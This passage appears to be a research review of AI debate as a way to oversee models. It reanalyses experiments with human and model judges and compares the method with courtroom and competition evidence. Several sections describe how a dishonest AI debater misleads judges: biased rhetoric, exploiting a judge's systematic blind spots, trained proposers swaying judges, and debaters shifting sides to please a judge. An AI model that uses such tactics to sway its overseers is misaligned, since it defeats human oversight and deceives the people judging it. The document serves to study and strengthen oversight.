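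The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept 507, dropping those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy. In the main debate condition, 92 people answered a question before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, 80 people questioned a single adviser. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

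The debate group started at 41.3%, which is strange because guessing would give 50%. Chance probably explains at least part of the gap, since 92 people guessing at random would land that far from 50% about one time in eight. Carro and colleagues wrote the false statements to be plausible, so these statements might have fooled people more often than not, but the other four groups answered the same kind of question and started between 50% and 52%.

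The 16-point gain in this group is probably too high an estimate, because accuracy started below 50% and would tend to drift back towards 50% even if people were guessing both times. But people who were guessing would be as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. In this group, 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer changed it, compared with only 4 of the 38 who began with the right one, so the improvement is real. Two of the other groups also read a debate and gave a new verdict before discussing it with anyone. With them included, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% among 324 people. This ten-point gain is a better estimate and is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001).

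Most of the gain in the main debate condition came from people with a false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy among people with a true general belief rose from 62% to 70%.

### Comparing debate with consultancy directly

Carro and colleagues report that debate improved accuracy and consultancy did not. One significant change and one non-significant change don't establish that the two protocols differ, and the paper doesn't test the difference directly for human judges. Final accuracy was nine points higher after debate, with a margin of error of about 15 points (a simple calculation from the group sizes). Including all 324 people who read a debate, the difference is ten points, with a margin of about 12. The gain in accuracy was 19 points larger for the original debate group than for the consultancy group (p ≈ 0.03),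 but this is partly because the debate group happened to start with lower accuracy, and the difference is no longer significant with all 324 people. The main limitation is that there were only 80 consultancies. Consultancy participants also earned less on average (£11.48 an hour against £16.93), which may have affected how carefully they read.

Counting judges who began with the wrong answer separately from those who began with the right one shows a clearer difference. The next table does this for both experiments, using counts reconstructed from the published percentages. The debate row for Carro and colleagues includes all 324 people.

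| Experiment | Protocol | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Consultancy corrected people's mistakes about as often as debate did. Debate was better at keeping people from abandoning correct answers, and this difference was statistically significant in both experiments. The title of the 2026 paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore emphasizes the wrong effect in its claim about humans.

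### Questions the debate did not cover

Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. After the debate about the American ban, for example, the new question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. These people were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who were asked about the claim they had seen debated. Carro and colleagues take this to suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related claims.

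What people learned may transfer to the second question, since anyone who has learned that Concorde carried passengers can work out the second answer. But there are too few data to tell. The 58.4% accuracy is not significantly better than guessing, and the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data are consistent with both full transfer and none. People's earlier accuracy (50.6%) is a weak baseline because it was measured on a different question.

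### Eight models as judges

Eight language models also judged the debates, reading each one twice with the order of the arguments swapped. Carro and colleagues first ran the models without telling them what to believe, then ran them again with instructions to hold the true general belief in half of these runs and the false one in the other half.

| Judge | No instructed belief | Instructed beliefs, average | Instructed false belief only |
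|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 53.1% → 51.3% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
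| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 63.1% → 43.8%* | 44.7% → 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5%* | 44.2% → 39.8% | 11.3% → 17.5% |

An asterisk marks a change that remained significant after correction for multiple tests; the last column was not corrected. Three of the 16 changes in the first two columns are significant improvements and two are significant declines. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after consultancies, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%.

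The results without instructed beliefs suggest that the five larger models make better use of a debate than people do, contrary to what the paper's title suggests. These models mostly knew the facts already, so they had few mistakes to correct. They corrected 42 of 115 wrong answers (37%), about the same share as people did, and abandoned only 41 of 865 right answers (5%), compared with 16% for people. Even Claude Sonnet 4 finished 20 points above the people. The comparison is rough, because the few mistakes the models had to correct may have been unusually hard ones, but it gives little reason to think that these models are worse than people at judging a debate.

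The title fits the three small open models much better, but even their poor results were largely due to the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the right answer came first, well above its starting accuracy, and 42.4% of the time when the same case came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Results from judges this sensitive to order provide little evidence about whether truth is persuasive.

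### A belief supplied by a prompt

The instructed judges were meant to stand in for people with prior beliefs. Their system prompt stated a belief and told the model to respond "authentically" from that perspective. After the debate, another prompt told it to judge only by that belief and the arguments, to ignore its general knowledge, and to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough. The model therefore had to set aside what it knew, for example about Concorde. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how a model trades off conflicting instructions rather than how it revises a belief. This fits the last column of the table, where the same false beliefs and the same debates made Gemini 2.5 Pro more accurate and GPT-5.2 less accurate.

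The models' answers also followed their instructed beliefs more closely than people's answers followed their real ones. A model's specific answer matched its general belief 87% of the time, against 67% for people. Among those given or holding false beliefs, the five larger models were initially right 4% to 18% of the time, and the groups of people 20% to 38%. The models' average stated confidence was 77% to 98%, while people were under 60% sure on average in most conditions. The prompt thus produced a firmer belief than a layperson's hunch about fusion. These results do not show whether it resembles a conviction that someone has held for years, because neither experiment with people tested such convictions.

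Rahman and colleagues imitated human judges more fully by giving GPT-4o the age, education, politics, religion and survey answers of a real participant. These persona judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona was right after 69.8%, and the human participants after 70.1%. Rahman and colleagues consider the results promising for supervising advanced models.

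The personas failed to simulate the participants, though. A faithful copy of the participants would also have been right about 70% of the time. With a persona, the model agreed with the corresponding person's verdict in 66% of debates, slightly less than without one (68%). Two judges with these accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. The personas made GPT-4o more accurate, for unknown reasons, but didn't make it judge much like the people they described. DEBATE, a 2025 benchmark described on Hugging Face, points to a similar problem in group discussions. It compared role-playing models with over 2,792 Americans discussing 107 controversial topics and found "critical discrepancies" in how opinions developed.

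### Panels of judges

Several judges might do better than one unreliable judge. Carro and colleagues compared voting with discussion. For voting, they took people who had separately read the same debate and put them into 72 groups of three after the fact. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Confidence was useful for weighting because people who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right 74% of the time.

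These are the largest gains in the study, but some of the increase is arithmetic. If each judge is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.47 this gives 0.46, and with p = 0.60 it gives 0.65. Voting moves accuracy further from chance, whether it starts below or above, so a 13-point improvement in individuals becomes a 19-point improvement in majorities. The 216 people in these groups did improve by 13 points individually.

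In the discussion condition, small groups of people talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their confidence rose. Simple voting reached practically the same final accuracy, 62.5%, so its larger gain comes mainly from its lower start. The practical advantage of voting is that it takes no extra time. People who discussed the debate with two language models improved slightly, from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

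Discussion did more harm when the panel consisted of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, two with one instructed belief and one with the opposite. Final accuracy was 55.3% with weighted votes, 53.8% with simple votes, 50.0% after discussion, and 44.0% when the judges had to agree. Part of the last result comes from scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted the 4% of panels that never agreed as wrong. This could account for most of the five points that panels required to agree lost during discussion. But judges who were outnumbered after the debate also gave in to the majority, changing their answers 25% of the time in free discussion and 54% of the time when they had to agree. Outnumbered judges who were right gave in somewhat more often than those who were wrong, but the difference was not significant.

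Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% on panels of seven copies of Claude. The mixed judges also had different demographic personas, so the benefit could come from the variety of models or of personas. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change final accuracy under any of the rules.

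### Questions with no right answer

Moral questions and matters of opinion have no answer key for scoring a judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used such questions to study the debaters instead. They started from the premise that lying means defending something you believe to be false. A debater assigned the wrong answer may sincerely believe it, and could then argue as well as an honest opponent.

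One study asked four models 300 questions, each several times and in different words, to find out what the models believed. It kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The models then chose a side to defend before a judge who was described as having a character at odds with their own view. They often switched to the side that judge would prefer, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

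The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, didn't play the character. All four debaters persuaded it more often when defending what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which side the debater believed, it rated those written against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant.

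The judge's own opinions could explain both findings. Haiku gave the same verdict on a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. When debaters took turns, it also favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings. If Haiku shares the debaters' moral views, for instance that judges shouldn't take bribes, a model defending its own belief is also defending Haiku's, and would win more often even if its arguments were no better. Repeating the test on questions where debater and judge disagree would show whether shared beliefs or better arguments explain the wins.

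## How judges are misled and what helps them

Even judges with no opinion on a question may respond to a debater's style as well as to the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* by changing one side's rhetoric in debates about detective stories. On average, judges moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side.

### Detective stories with one side changed

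Liu and colleagues used four short mysteries with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accuses the culprit and another accuses the innocent character whom readers of the story had suspected most. Each side first gives the facts that favour it, then makes its accusation, then answers the other side. Neither may invent facts. The judge reads the debate but not the story.

In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The thief is Fiona Duncan, and the clue is the marks her pointed heels leave in the carpet. The innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets.

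Liu and colleagues tried four kinds of rhetoric, each aimed at a known weakness in human judgement. For each of four stories, they made one debate with no changes. For each kind of rhetoric, they then made two debates in which the truthful side used it and two in which the false side did. This gave 17 debates per story and 68 in total.

Changing either side makes it possible to tell persuasion from confusion. If the new rhetoric only confused judges, they would become less accurate whichever side used it. If it persuaded them, they would become more accurate when the truthful side used it and less accurate when the false side did. The results, calculated from the published counts for 369 people who each judged one debate, fit persuasion:

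| Side with the changed rhetoric | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 51% |
| Truthful side | about 60% |
| False side | about 43% |

The 8.6-point shift is half the gap between the last two rows. Its 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points (p = .002). The evidence for each kind of rhetoric alone is much weaker:

| Rhetoric | Weakness it targets | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Giving too much weight to early information | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
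| Fallacies | Overlooking bad logic | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Taking technical language for expertise | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Taking a longer argument for a better one | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of these shifts is statistically significant, since only 72 to 76 people judged each kind. The four estimates are too similar to show which kind works best. The longer speeches also gave judges more evidence, so judges weren't necessarily wrong to prefer them.

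Before recruiting anyone, Liu and colleagues showed the debates to six language models. They kept a changed debate only if at least one model moved towards the side with the new rhetoric and none moved away, and they rewrote the rest. The 8.6 points therefore come from rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and the same kinds of rhetoric might have less effect without this selection. However, training a debater against a model judge would select rhetoric in a similar way, over many more attempts. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which rhetoric to use, but the proposer that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 learned to sway its judge without such instructions.

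The study doesn't show that debate is worse than the alternatives, because it didn't test consultancy, where a lone consultant could use the same rhetoric with nobody to answer it. It also didn't test debates in which both sides used the rhetoric, as two copies of a trained model might. Some of the effect could cancel out in those debates. The judges were right in only 51% of the unchanged debates, so they were doing no better than guessing even before anyone tried to mislead them. They might have been harder to sway if the evidence had given them a firmer view.

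### Whether judges notice

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed biased argument. Of those who had read a changed debate, 55% said yes, as did 49% of those who had read an unchanged one. Only 30% of the first group could name the side with the changed rhetoric. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that noticing the bias may have led them to discount the argument. But they answered after voting, so some may have called a side biased because they had just voted against it. The judges who named the correct side were no more accurate than the others, and judges who said they were familiar with the kind of bias in their debate chose the side with the changed rhetoric just as often as those who were not.

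Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder. Running each story in both orders would settle this.

### Trusting a model that is usually right

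People can also go wrong without clever rhetoric, because they expect the model to be right. Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. They suspect that this result, which looks like successful oversight, came partly from a simpler strategy in which people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

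Suppose a person feels sure of the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and is right on 38 of them, while the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question.

| Who answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The person, guessing on the other 60 | 38 + 30 = 68 |
| The model | 75 |
| The person on 40, the model on 60 | 38 + 45 = 83 |

The pair does better than either member alone, even though the person accepted all 15 of the model's mistakes on the 60 questions where oversight was needed. If a better model is right 98% of the time, the pair is right about 97% of the time, so the person makes the result slightly worse. An experiment with today's model could therefore make this strategy look like a good way to supervise a stronger one.

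In the 2022 data on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They were most accurate when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model had the same pattern. This fits the suspected strategy, but hard questions could also cause both longer chats and more mistakes. The pattern did not appear on QuALITY, where people could not have known the answers beforehand, so the strategy can't explain any benefit there.

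In Recchia and colleagues' own experiments, participants were unlikely to know the answers, and the advantage of working together disappeared. This would be expected if the advantage depended on what people already knew. In the first experiment, people who had read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. Neither group beat the model's 75%.

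In the second experiment, participants stated their confidence for every question at the start, after reading GPT-4's answer, and after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but this guidance didn't make them more accurate. When experts reviewed the guidance for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, they thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

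Doing research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, even wrong ones, though their confidence rose more when the answer was right. Many participants explained their increased confidence by saying they had found nothing that contradicted the model. If they had weighed the evidence correctly, their confidence in wrong answers would have fallen on average as they learned more, although finding no contradiction can justify more confidence in a single case.

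Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but everyone saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so the experiment can't separate the influence of that answer from the difficulty of researching surgery or contract law in 20 minutes. Adding a group that did its research before seeing the answer would help separate them. The experiment also didn't include debate, in which an opponent would have had a reason to find the missing contradiction.

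### Mistakes that a dishonest debater can seek out

Buhl and colleagues worry about systematic errors, including those caused by human biases. They think that moral and emotional biases would matter less in judging AI research than elsewhere, but that failures of reasoning would remain.

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) considers debates that break a claim into smaller and smaller parts. As Carro and colleagues summarise the argument, systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. Suppose a judge is always wrong about the same 1% of claims. It would be right 99% of the time on claims picked at random, but a dishonest debater can choose how to build its case, and needs only one false step that the judge will accept. If it can choose among 200 unrelated claims, the chance that the judge is wrong about at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰,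 or about 87%. An honest opponent may point out the false step and still lose. The outcome therefore depends on the judge's accuracy on the worst claim a debater can reach, which average accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't measure.

Voudouris and colleagues argue that juries could reduce this risk, particularly if their members are diverse. A majority vote can correct one judge's blind spot if the other judges don't share it. If they do, adding judges lowers accuracy, even if they decide independently. For example, if each judge has a 40% chance of being right about a claim, the majority will be right about 35% of the time with three judges and 29% with seven.

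Models may be too alike to make good juries. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct, with no debaters. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and the best jury of three 89.61%. The paper explains this with a formula for the variance of the jury's error:

variance = ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

Here K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With three judges, the variance falls to a third of a single judge's if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 93% if the correlation is 0.9. The best judges in the study shared most of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that discussion helped mixed panels but not panels of copies of one model, which also supports using diverse judges. But their debaters argued fixed statements, so no panel faced an opponent searching for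 a weakness its members shared.

The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests changing the debate instead of the judge. It assumes the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a statement and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may also tamper with some of the judge's answers, so Alice needs an argument that survives a few wrong answers in the worst places. This would make it harder to win with a lie that depends on one blind spot, but Alice might also lose when she is right if her argument depends on a single step.

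### Which aids have helped

Experimenters have given judges many kinds of help, often several at once. The tests below come closest to isolating each aid's effect.

| Aid | Test | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified quotations | Khan and colleagues removed quotations from debates | Model | Less accurate without them |
| Training with feedback | Anthropic trained its judge on correct answers | Model | Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% |
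| Questions to debaters | Khan and colleagues ran debates with and without them | People and models | No difference for people; models did worse |
| Written research guidance | Recchia and colleagues gave it to half the participants | People | No benefit |
| Online search | Recchia and colleagues compared confidence before and after | People | More confidence in the model, right or wrong |
| Length limits | Kenton and colleagues trained models with and without them | Model | Training collapsed without a limit |
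| Confidence thresholds | Carro and colleagues discarded doubtful verdicts | People | Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, with 27.6% of verdicts left |

Verified quotations are the best-supported way to help judges, but they protect only against invented evidence. Debaters in Liu and colleagues' study had to keep to the facts of the story, and their rhetoric still influenced judges. Quotations also can't settle every question. Among the debates that people judged wrongly in Khan and colleagues' experiment, 26% had a correct answer that was hard to demonstrate by quoting the story. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or missed important evidence, which better quotations might not have prevented.

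It is less clear whether training helps people. Liu and colleagues gave every judge a practice debate with feedback, and Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after each session, but neither study had a comparison group without feedback. Training might teach judges to look for physical evidence. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges who said they had relied mainly on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But most of them had judged the two stories on which people did best. In the necklace story, where the heel marks were the clue, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 others. In a story about a missing football player, those who relied on it did slightly worse than the rest. Telling judges to look for physical evidence may therefore help only when it points to the culprit.

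Search tools and length limits both need cleaner tests with people. Recchia and colleagues let everyone search, so they can't say how accurate people would have been without searching. A debate experiment could give a search tool to a random half of the judges and record whether they looked for evidence against the side they already favoured. To test length, experimenters could give people short and long versions of the same arguments, with no extra evidence in the long ones.

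Confidence thresholds are easy to apply, but they leave questions below the threshold unanswered. They also work only if confident judges are usually right. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. In the changed debates, each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds that the judge had chosen the side with the changed rhetoric, although this result was only just significant (p = .048). Training could make confident mistakes more common, because a debater rewarded for the judge's confidence gains most from a lie that makes the judge feel sure.

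## Evidence from courts and competitive debate

English and American trials resemble AI debates in that two lawyers argue for opposite verdicts before a judge or jury who didn't see what happened. Supporters of this system say it brings out the truth. Since the 1970s, psychologists, lawyers and economists have tested parts of that claim, mostly in laboratory experiments with students, because researchers have no independent way to know the correct verdict in a real trial.

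### Who presents the evidence

In adversarial procedure, the parties present the evidence. Each side calls its own witnesses, the opposing lawyer cross-examines them, and the judge or jury mostly listens. In inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, the court investigates. *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (Damaska, 1975) describes a judge who reads a file on the case beforehand, lets witnesses tell their stories and then questions them. The lawyers can add a few questions at the end.

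Damaska sees risks in both inquisitorial and adversarial trials. A judge who has read the file forms a theory early and may favour testimony that fits it. An adversarial judge can keep an open mind for longer, but may never hear a fact that neither side wants to reveal. Lawyers also rehearse their witnesses, who may unconsciously fill gaps in their memory with what the lawyer seems to want. Cross-examination can make a reliable witness look unreliable.

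Judges who read the hidden story directly are the closest thing in the AI experiments to an inquisitorial judge. They did better than judges of debates, but debate is meant for questions that the judge can't investigate alone.

### Law students as lawyers and judges

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran a series of experiments on trial procedure at the University of North Carolina. In one from 1972, which Damaska reviews, students acting as judges decided whether a man in a tavern brawl had used lawful force against an attacker. They heard 25 facts in his favour and 25 against. In the adversarial version, two students each read out one side's facts, and in the other version, one student read out all 50. The researchers had led half of the judges to expect a guilty defendant. Those judges convicted more often when one student read out all the facts, while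 the procedure made no significant difference to the other judges' verdicts.

Adversarial presentation therefore seemed to counteract bias, but Damaska points out that the experiment didn't measure accuracy. Nobody had established whether the force was lawful, so the judges who stuck to their expectation may have been right. The judges also had no false testimony to detect, because they were meant to accept every statement as fact. In the supposedly nonadversarial version, the judge only listened, although the main feature of a nonadversarial system is that the judge asks questions.

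A later experiment in the series, *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), looked at the lawyers. It had 104 law students investigate a similar fight by buying facts, each costing more than the last. Half of them worked for a client and earned more if the client won. The others were neutral and had to help the judge reach a fair decision. The experimenters controlled what share of the facts favoured each side.

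Partisan lawyers searched harder only when the evidence was against them. With 25% of the facts in their favour, they bought about 26 on average, compared with 20 for neutral lawyers. Otherwise there was no significant difference. The judge received about the same number of distinct facts under every arrangement, which contradicts the claim that opposed lawyers bring out more of them. The arrangement did change the balance of the evidence:

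| Lawyers | Whose share of the facts | Share found → share presented |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | Either side's | 50% → 50%; 25% → 25% |
| One partisan, one neutral | The partisan's client | 50% → 60%; 25% → 33%; 75% → 88% |
| Two partisan | The weaker side's | 50% → 50%; 25% → 36% |

In an experiment by Lind and colleagues, two partisans made the weaker case look stronger than it was. Lind and colleagues say this could be useful when the first facts found are unrepresentative, but that it understates the stronger side's case when those facts are representative. Their experiment can't show which happens more often, because the share of favourable facts was fixed and a longer search could never correct a false first impression. AI debates that give both sides the same word limit may help the weaker side even more.

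Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that experimental subjects preferred adversarial trials whatever legal system they were used to. This preference does not show that adversarial trials are accurate.

### What an arbitrator can learn from silence

Economists have asked when self-interested parties will reveal the truth. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears from two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. The adversarial procedure does better even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because an arbitrator who hears from both sides can decide which one has to prove its case.

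In a simplified example, a plaintiff claims that a defendant broke a contract, and the claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, the plaintiff can prove it 90% of the time. If it is false, the defendant can prove it is false 50% of the time. Both parties can hide proof but not forge it.

1. Each party shows any proof that helps its case and hides any that doesn't.
2. If someone shows proof, the arbitrator decides correctly.
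3. If nobody does, the plaintiff's silence is more suspicious, because a plaintiff with a true claim would usually have proof. The arbitrator therefore rules for the defendant.
4. This is wrong only when the claim is true and the plaintiff has no proof, which happens in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of cases.

An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds proof 70% of the time, the average of the two parties, has to guess in the other 30% of cases and is wrong in 15% overall. In general, if the parties can prove a true case with probabilities p and d, the error rates are:

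adversarial error = ½ × (1 − the larger of p and d)

inquisitorial error = ½ × (1 − the average of p and d)

The advantage depends on the arbitrator knowing which party is more likely to have proof. An arbitrator who wrongly expected proof from the defendant would err in 25% of cases, more than by investigating alone. In this simplified version, the advantage also disappears when p and d are equal, as they roughly are in a hidden-passage debate, where two copies of one model read the same story.

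The example also assumes that proof is impossible to forge and easy to recognise. Quotation checks prevent forgery in debates about stories, but nothing comparable exists for an argument in physics. If a party with a true case could always prove it, the arbitrator would never be wrong. Obfuscated arguments are a problem because the honest side knows the answer but can't prove it.

Other models are less favourable to opposed advocates. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, assume that parties know more than a court does but that each presents only its most favourable evidence, while a neutral investigator averages a sample. Neither method is always better. Unusual evidence can mislead a judge who hears only the extremes. For example, if five witnesses put a car's speed at 48, 50, 50, 52 and 80, the midpoint of the extremes is 64 but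 the average is 56.

Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial trials achieve a given level of justice at a lower social cost. However, each party can investigate only as far as its wealth allows, so an inquisitorial system may still be better. Two copies of an AI model can have equal computing budgets, but an honest debater may need far more computing to find a flaw than the dishonest one needed to hide it.

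### Students paid to mislead

*Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) tested competing advocates on questions with known answers. The 324 participants, all university students, had 60 seconds for each two-option mathematics problem. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank.

For each problem, the experimenters showed the answer to two students, the "experts", who each recommended an option to the other students, the listeners. One expert gained 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every listener who answered wrongly. The other had the opposite incentives. Listeners knew about these incentives, but not which expert had which. In some sessions the experts also exchanged reasons over three rounds, and listeners read the transcript. In others, the experimenters fined experts for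 lying or replaced false recommendations with true ones.

The next table combines these results with those of *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), a second analysis of the same experiments. One of the earnings figures exceeds the 50-cent maximum because the figures are statistical estimates.

| What listeners received | Gain in accuracy over working alone | Earnings per easy problem | Earnings per difficult problem |
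|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | – | 29 cents | 2 cents |
| Recommendations only | 14 points | 25 cents | 13 cents |
| Recommendations and reasons | 44 points | 45 cents | 12 cents |
| Recommendations, $1 fine for lying | 51 points | 44 cents | 36 cents |
| Recommendations, $15 fine for lying | 56 points | 53 cents | 40 cents |
| Recommendations, every lie corrected | 54 points | 45 cents | 38 cents |

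The 14-point gain from recommendations alone was not quite statistically significant, and it came from problems on which both experts told the truth. When the two experts agreed, they were nearly always right, and listeners seem to have assumed this.

When experts gave reasons, the one paid to mislead lied every time, so listeners always saw a disagreement, but they still did much better than when experts gave only recommendations. This is some of the best evidence from outside AI research that an exchange of arguments can help a judge. But the reasons helped only on easy problems, which more than half of the students could solve alone. On difficult problems, listeners earned 12 cents with reasons and 13 without. If nobody left a problem blank, 12 cents corresponds to being right 62% of the time. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the arguments were too hard to follow or turned into mutual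 accusations of lying. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of rebuttals from that of the first reasons.

They also conclude that reasons closed the gap between students with higher and lower mathematics scores, because it was no longer statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, since the gap only shrank from 12 cents with recommendations alone to 11 cents when experts had to pay to give reasons and 7 cents when reasons were free. Weaker students did earn much more with reasons than alone, though.

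### Fines and cross-examination

In theory, a fine works if lying always leaves the expert worse off than telling the truth. With 11 listeners, an expert paid to mislead earns at most $5.50 from a lie, so a $15 fine leaves a loss of at least $9.50, while telling the truth costs at most $5.50. A $1 fine doesn't guarantee that lying is worse. The expert gains $1 for each listener whom a lie turns from the right answer to the wrong one, so a lie that turns two listeners gains more than the fine takes away.

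Even the $1 fine made experts more truthful by 41 percentage points, almost as much as the $15 fine (44 points). Perhaps any fine makes students reluctant to lie at all. A model trained to maximise its reward might instead learn to lie when the gain exceeds the fine.

The results for individual conditions were also erratic. When the experimenters checked experts half the time, listeners earned 43 cents per difficult problem if the fine for a detected lie was $1, but only 14 cents if it was $2. A higher fine shouldn't make listeners do worse, so small differences between conditions mean little.

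Fines and corrections depended on an experimenter who knew the answer. Courts have perjury laws as a weaker substitute, and AI developers can check quotations or run code. But developers have no reliable way to decide whom to fine on questions that nobody can check. Irving and colleagues' rule that a debater caught lying should lose has the same limit, because the judge has to recognise the lie.

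The psychologist Margaret Kovera's research summary *Expert Evidence* reports that cross-examination doesn't seem to make jurors better at noticing flawed scientific methods. Jurors who hear an opposing expert point out flaws become more sceptical of expert evidence in general. Suppose a juror believes 80% of sound studies and 60% of flawed ones. If an opposing expert lowers these figures to 60% and 40%, the juror accepts fewer flawed studies but is no better at telling them from sound ones.

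### Tournaments and audience votes

Debating competitions produce many verdicts, but these are weak evidence of which side is correct. Motions usually concern policies or values, so they have no agreed answer to check the verdict against. Organisers assign the sides, and judges score how well each team argued rather than whether it was right. If the stronger team wins whichever side it draws, each side will win about half the time even when one of them is clearly correct. A side that wins 60% of the time may be correct, or it may just be easier to defend.

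Audience votes before and after a debate have a similar problem. Suppose support for a motion rises from 60% to 65%, while opposition rises from 20% to 35% as undecided people make up their minds. The opposition wins under a rule that rewards the larger gain, although most of the audience still disagrees with it. The side that began with fewer votes also had more people to win over. The New York University experiments avoided these problems by giving university debaters questions with known answers.

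Being assigned a side also affects what speakers believe. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to one side of a legal argument. Within 40 minutes, their predictions were substantially biased towards that side. A person who defends a wrong answer may therefore come to believe it, so human debates are a weaker test of whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

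### Persuaders stronger than people

In courts and tournaments, people try to persuade other people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, argued in the comments on Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021) that human judgement may fail against a much stronger persuader. He thinks people evolved to resist roughly as much pressure as other people could put on them, and that a system that searches much harder for arguments people rate highly will find ones that exploit their errors.

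Yudkowsky's reasoning starts from a simple model:

rating of an argument = its real merit + the judge's error

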